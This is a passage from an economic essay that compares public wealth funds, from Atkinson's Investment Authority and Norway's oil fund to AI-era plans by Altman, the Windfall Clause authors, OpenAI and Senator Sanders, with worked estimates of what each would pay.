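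Britain could not have matched this, mainly because it has twelve times as many people. If it had saved all £200 billion and earned 5 per cent a year above inflation for 35 years, withdrawing nothing, it would now have about £1.1 trillion. That is around £16,000 per person, about a twentieth of the Norwegian figure. Saving the money would also have meant higher taxes or lower spending in the 1980s. Atkinson and Hamilton (2016; Giles Atkinson, not Tony) simulated a British oil fund for 1975 to 2010, but doubted that anyone could say whether Britain had "wasted" its oil, because it is hard to work out what would otherwise have happened. They found that a new fund fed by shale gas and oil would reach a similar size only under optimistic assumptions.

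### Why buy shares?

Repaying £100 of debt raises the state's net worth by as much as buying £100 of shares, and it is safer. Shares usually earn more than the government pays in interest, but investors demand that higher return because shares are risky, and with a public fund the taxpayer carries the risk. Norway's fund lost 485 billion kroner in 2018 and 1,637 billion in 2022, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Annual report 2025*. It still made about 10,800 billion over the ten years to 2025, because Norway could wait for prices to recover. A government that had borrowed to invest might have to sell in a slump, when its tax revenue was also falling.

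Automation is a better reason for the state to hold shares. If profits grow at the expense of wages, a state that relies on taxing wages loses revenue. Shares would make up some of that loss, while repaying debt would not. But share prices already reflect the profits investors expect. A fund that buys an automation company after its prospects are widely known will gain only if the company does better than investors expected, so the state would need to buy early or hold a broad range of companies.

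The British state already has a stake in company profits through its 25 per cent corporation tax, and it didn't have to buy that stake or share in the losses. A fund can add to this by owning foreign companies that Britain can't tax, which matters if most of the firms that profit from automation are based elsewhere.

Yee, who found the endowment timid, also objected to Proposal 7, arguing that the state might earn a better return by building infrastructure than by buying shares or property. That may well be true of a good railway line, and nothing in the proposal prevents the government from building one. But much of the benefit of infrastructure goes to its users rather than to the Treasury as income, so building it does less to give the state a share of profits.

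Finally, the state could pay the money out. This would give people the security and independence that Meade valued, and let those with expensive debts repay them. A fund, however, provides income for people not yet born, who would get nothing from a payment their grandparents had spent. A fund that makes regular payments can help both current and future generations to some extent, and the payments give voters a reason to protect it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since the early 1980s, and Verso's article reports that Alaskan politicians hardly dare touch it.

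### Control and political interference

Politicians might use a fund to rescue failing firms in marginal constituencies or to reward friends. Atkinson's limit to minority stakes makes this harder, though a government with 10 per cent of a company can still put pressure on its managers. Norway has stronger safeguards, because its fund's managers must seek the highest return they can get at an acceptable risk and may invest only abroad, where Norwegian politicians have little reason to favour particular companies. A British fund that invested only abroad would avoid most of the danger, but it would give up any influence over how British companies treat their workers.

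Atkinson complained in his article that people whose pension funds own shares have no say in what the companies do, yet the same would be true of citizens whose state holds shares and does not vote them. If the fund does vote its shares, politicians will want to decide how, but if it does not, managers answer to fewer owners, which matters more as the fund grows. *Inequality, Public Wealth, and the Federal Shareholder* (Corneo 2016) proposes two separate institutions for public capital: a socially responsible sovereign wealth fund and a "Federal Shareholder". Dividing the work would at least let one of them concentrate on returns.

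A later government may also close the fund. According to the Progressive Economics Group's *Citizens' wealth funds*, Sweden set one up in the early 1980s, and the incoming Conservatives closed it in 1991, when it was worth about 7 per cent of the economy. Atkinson thought his idea could win support on the right, and told The Independent that Boris Johnson, then the Conservative mayor of London, had also proposed a British fund.

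### A fund without oil

Britain last ran a budget surplus in 2000–01, so it would have to close its deficit before it could save in the way Atkinson described. Even then, the fund would grow slowly. Suppose the government put in 1 per cent of national income every year, reinvested all the returns, and earned 2 percentage points more than the economy's growth rate. After 20 years the fund would be worth about 24 per cent of national income, and an annual payout of 4 per cent would provide about 1 per cent of national income. Reaching three-quarters of national income, Atkinson's lower figure for 1979, would take about 46 years.

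A one-off levy on private wealth would be quicker, but Meade argued that people would stop saving unless they believed the government would never repeat it. They would believe this only if the levy were so large that no second one was needed, and a levy that large would be very hard to carry out.

Another method, which the Progressive Economics Group traces back to Meade, is a yearly levy paid in shares. A company with 100 million shares might issue 1 million new ones to the fund each year. After ten years the fund would own 10 million of 110 million shares, or about 9 per cent. The company pays no cash, but the levy is still a tax on its other owners, because they hold a smaller part of the company. The Conversation's *How social wealth funds could tackle inequality* suggests paying the proceeds of privatisation, which came to £32 billion in 2015, into a fund. That would stop the state from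 spending the proceeds, but it would not make the state richer, because it would only be swapping one asset for another.

IPPR's 2018 plan would use asset sales, new taxes and some borrowing to build a Citizens' Wealth Fund of £186 billion by 2029–30, which would then pay £10,000 to every 25-year-old. The plan joins Atkinson's two proposals by paying for the endowment from the fund instead of from inheritance tax. The fund would be roughly large enough. A 4 per cent return on £186 billion is £7.4 billion, enough for 740,000 grants, and about 720,000 people were born in Britain in 2005 and will turn 25 in 2030. But immigration would raise the number of claimants, and the fund would shrink in real terms unless the 4 per cent return were on top of inflation. Of the fund's three sources of money, only the taxes would raise the state's net worth at the start.

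Britain's National Wealth Fund, set up in 2024, has a different purpose, despite its name. It grew out of the UK Infrastructure Bank and has £27.8 billion to lend, invest or offer as guarantees, mostly for clean energy and industrial projects that might not otherwise attract private money. It pays nothing to citizens, and the government judges it largely by how much private investment it brings in. The fund that Canada's federal government announced in 2026 is also meant to invest in projects at home alongside private money. Both governments run deficits, so in effect they are borrowing to invest, as in the third row of the table. Their net worth will rise only if the projects earn more than the interest, which is hard when private investors are reluctant to finance those projects alone.

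## Plans to share AI wealth: Altman's fund, the Windfall Clause and public stakes

Atkinson's Investment Authority would buy its shares with public money. Most later plans to give the public a stake in AI would instead have companies hand over shares or money. There is no sign that Atkinson inspired them. Sam Altman credited the land tax in his plan to Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist, and did not mention Atkinson.

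### The American Equity Fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that software would do more and more of people's work and that power would shift from labour to capital. He therefore wanted to tax capital and make every citizen an owner of it. Each year, large companies would give his American Equity Fund new shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all citizens over 18, who could use them as they wished.

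Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He put the value of US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double, and allowed for a 15 per cent fall in value caused by the taxes:

($50tn + $30tn) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600

Without the 15 per cent fall, the estimate would be $16,000. About $8,500 of the $13,600 would come from companies and $5,100 from land. The estimate is slightly too high because it includes smaller companies, which would pay nothing.

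Altman's estimate of a 15 per cent fall in values is probably too low. Suppose a piece of land earns its owner $4 a year and sells for $100. Buyers who still want to earn 4 per cent after paying the tax will offer only about $62, or 38 per cent less. Share prices would fall for the same reason, because issuing new shares every year would shrink existing owners' stakes. If land and share prices both fell by 38 per cent, the payout would be about $9,800. Altman expected AI to speed up growth, which could make up the difference, and he welcomed cheaper land.

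The land tax also has a legal problem. The US Constitution requires the federal government to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, and a land tax is the standard example of a direct tax. A state with half as much land value per person as another would therefore need twice the tax rate. Altman proposed a constitutional amendment for a different purpose, which was to limit the rates so that voters could not keep giving themselves more money.

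Despite its name, the fund would own very little, because it would give the shares away each year. If it kept them, the other owners' part of each company would shrink by 2.5 per cent a year, leaving them with 78 per cent (0.975¹⁰) after ten years and the fund with 22 per cent. On Altman's assumptions, that holding would be worth about $19 trillion, and paying out 4 per cent of it would give each adult roughly $3,000 a year. That is much less than $8,500, but the payments could continue even if a later government abolished the tax. Giving the shares away pays more at once, but people who need cash will sell them, mostly to people who already have savings.

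Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. Citizens who own shares also have a reason to want companies to do well. He admitted that companies might pay more cash to shareholders instead of investing it, because holding less cash lowers a company's market value and therefore its tax.

### The Windfall Clause

Altman's taxes would apply whether or not AI made anyone rich. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, instead proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any "extremely large profits", meaning profits they could not earn without AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm the technology caused. Altman thanked O'Keefe, among others, for reading drafts of his essay.

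The clause measures profits against world output, so the threshold rises as the world gets richer. Suppose a company promises nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of those between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything higher. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The company would then owe the following:

| Yearly profit | Donation | Per person worldwide |
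|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 10 cents |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | $21 |

No company has come close to earning $2 trillion in a year, so the promise costs very little to make now. That makes it easier to get companies to sign, but signing is weak evidence of what they will do later.

Whether the promise would bind depends on who could enforce it. A public statement gives nobody a clear right to sue. A contract with a charity or a government would be stronger, but the company could still move its AI business to another firm or spend its profits before they crossed the threshold. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to the nonprofit that controlled it. It dropped the cap in 2025, long before any investor had reached it, and gave the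 nonprofit ordinary shares instead. No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5 per cent stake

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a 13-page paper on economic policy in April 2026. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the ideas "early and exploratory", and Altman told Axios they were a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth driven by AI. It could invest in a range of long-term assets and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Progress wiki's summary, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), notes that the paper gives no size, tax rate or source of money for the fund, and leaves governments and AI companies to work out together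 how to start it.

In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the US government 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). According to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, OpenAI's 5 per cent would be worth about $42.6 billion, and nothing indicated that Anthropic, Google or Meta had agreed to do the same. Divided among some 340 million Americans, that is about $125 each. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

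Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may also offer the government a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned 5 per cent of them would lose money whenever a new rule reduced their value. A loss of $6 a person would hardly matter to voters, but officials who had staked their reputations on the fund might still hesitate to introduce such a rule.

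### Sanders's 50 per cent stake

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants ten times as much. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robots. Each would pay in new shares until the government held half of the company. A firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, reducing its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%.

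The U.S. Senate text would block several ways of avoiding the tax. The government would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. If a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. If a company paid too little, the government would calculate the penalty as though the tax rate were 60 per cent.

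A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and fill as many company board seats as those votes allowed. The directors it chose could put workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Atkinson's Investment Authority, by contrast, would hold only minority stakes.

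In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in the New York Times, Sanders argued that AI is built on people's books, songs, computer code and research, which companies mostly used without permission or payment. Atkinson made a similar argument about technology that taxpayers had funded. Sanders's argument is a good reason to give the public some of the profits, but it does not show that the share should be half, or that only Americans should benefit, since the companies took their material from all over the world. The Windfall Clause fits his argument better, because its donations would go to humanity as a whole.

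Sanders also wants the public to have control over AI. He argues that a few billionaires should not decide how it develops, and that the public should be able to block harmful decisions and slow the technology down. Neither cash payments nor a 5 per cent stake can give the public that power.

### Would it pay $1,000 a year?

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office estimated that a 5 per cent annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The dividend is yearly, although Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), gives it as monthly. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year and empty the fund in under two years.

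The source of the $350 billion is less clear. The bill rules out any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Since the other half of the shares would earn the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Many AI companies pay no dividend, because they are losing money or investing everything they earn. If dividends averaged 0.5 per cent of the companies' value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. With half the votes, the commission could press for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

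The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would not give anyone a right to a payment, even if the money were there. Its official summary describes a yearly dividend of 5 per cent, but the bill itself only allows Congress to spend up to that amount, less running costs. Congress could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of payments to individuals.

Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lose value, they will bear the losses, not the government. The government would lose no money it had put in, but if the companies' value halved, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and a 5 per cent payout would drop to about $515 a person.

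### Concentration in one industry

Owning a single industry may be reasonable insurance against the harm that industry could cause, though it is usually a poor way to save. If AI replaces many workers and its makers earn enormous profits, the fund grows when people need it most. The fund shrinks if AI disappoints, but then fewer people lose their jobs.

The fund would fail if AI replaced workers but competition kept its price low. Most of the gains would go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, and shares in AI companies would pay little to people who had lost their wages. Sanders's fund would also own chip, data-centre and robot makers, which reduces this risk only slightly. Altman's 2021 plan handles the risk better because it taxes all large companies, including those that only use AI. It also taxes land, which might rise in value as other things got cheaper.

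Some critics who share Sanders's aims would rather have the state build its own AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points to Apertus, a publicly developed model that is weaker than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models but far more transparent. A good public model could push companies to behave better and might keep prices down. It would help people who use AI, but it would not replace lost wages.

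### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owned half of the AI industry would also write the industry's safety rules. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, argues that the government could not stay neutral, because it also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them. A rule that delayed a profitable product would reduce the payments to every voter. Sanders answers that the commission must promote public safety as well as returns, but Congress writes the laws, and its members would hear from voters who wanted their dividend.

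The conflict could also lead to bailouts. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the state would have a reason never to let AI companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, predicts that giving the government seats on company boards would distort incentives and slow innovation. Sanders would partly agree, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. They disagree mainly about whether AI is moving too fast. Someone who thinks it is might still prefer a safety regulator that owns no shares, because its income would not depend on its decisions.

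### Can the government take the shares?

DeHaven also objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds hold income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. AI companies belong to other people, including workers whose pension funds own shares in them. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation but allows taxes, which is presumably why the bill describes the transfer as an excise tax on AI activity.

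Shareholders would almost certainly sue. They could argue that a tax of half a company, with votes and board seats attached, is really a seizure. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which would have to be divided among the states by population. The outcome is hard to predict, because no federal tax has worked this way. Altman's voluntary 5 per cent would avoid most of these problems, but only for companies that agreed to it.

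### Where the plans stood in December 2026

The Trump administration has been friendly to the idea of public stakes but has not set out a detailed plan. President Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. DeHaven notes that an executive order cannot create such a fund. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that he favoured making the public partners in the AI revolution, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump would meet AI companies about the idea and had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM. Vice President JD Vance also signalled support that month.

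A stake of this kind might pay citizens nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that income from the government's existing shares is not earmarked for any specific use, and that no programme would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

Roll Call (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders plans instead to reintroduce at that point a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Trump could veto either bill if Congress passed it.

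The public may be more willing than Congress to take stakes in AI companies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults, in which 69 per cent supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. Chance alone would usually move the result of a survey this size by only 2 or 3 points, but the wording of the question could matter much more. People might answer differently if it mentioned that pension funds would lose half of their stake in these companies.

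In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August 2026. Any British fund would face a difficulty that Sanders's would not, because most leading AI companies are American and Britain has little power to make them issue shares to it. Britain would have to buy the shares or tax what the companies earn there.

### The AI plans beside Atkinson's

At a return of 4 per cent, Atkinson's £10,000 endowment yields £400 a year, while Altman's $13,500 a year would require capital of $337,500. Giving every adult that much capital would take $84 trillion, almost the whole value of US companies on Altman's own assumptions. His plan could pay so much only because it would distribute newly taxed wealth every year instead of the return on a fund. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 for each American, more than Atkinson's endowment, but nobody could withdraw their share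 to pay for training or a deposit on a home.

| Plan | Source of money | Owner | What a person receives | Does it depend on AI profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson's capital endowment | Tax on gifts and inheritances | Each young adult | About £10,000, once | No |
| Atkinson's Investment Authority | Budget surpluses | The state | Public services or lower taxes | Partly, through its shares |
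| American Equity Fund | Yearly 2.5% taxes on large companies and private land | Citizens, once they receive the shares | About $13,500 a year after a decade, by Altman's estimate | Partly, through share and land prices |
| Windfall Clause | Donations from extremely large AI profits | The company, until it donates | No fixed amount | Entirely |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | A public fund | Possibly a share of the returns | Depends on what it buys |
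| Sanders's bill | New shares equal to half of each large AI company | A federal trust fund | About $1,000 a year, if dividends are high enough and Congress agrees | Almost entirely |
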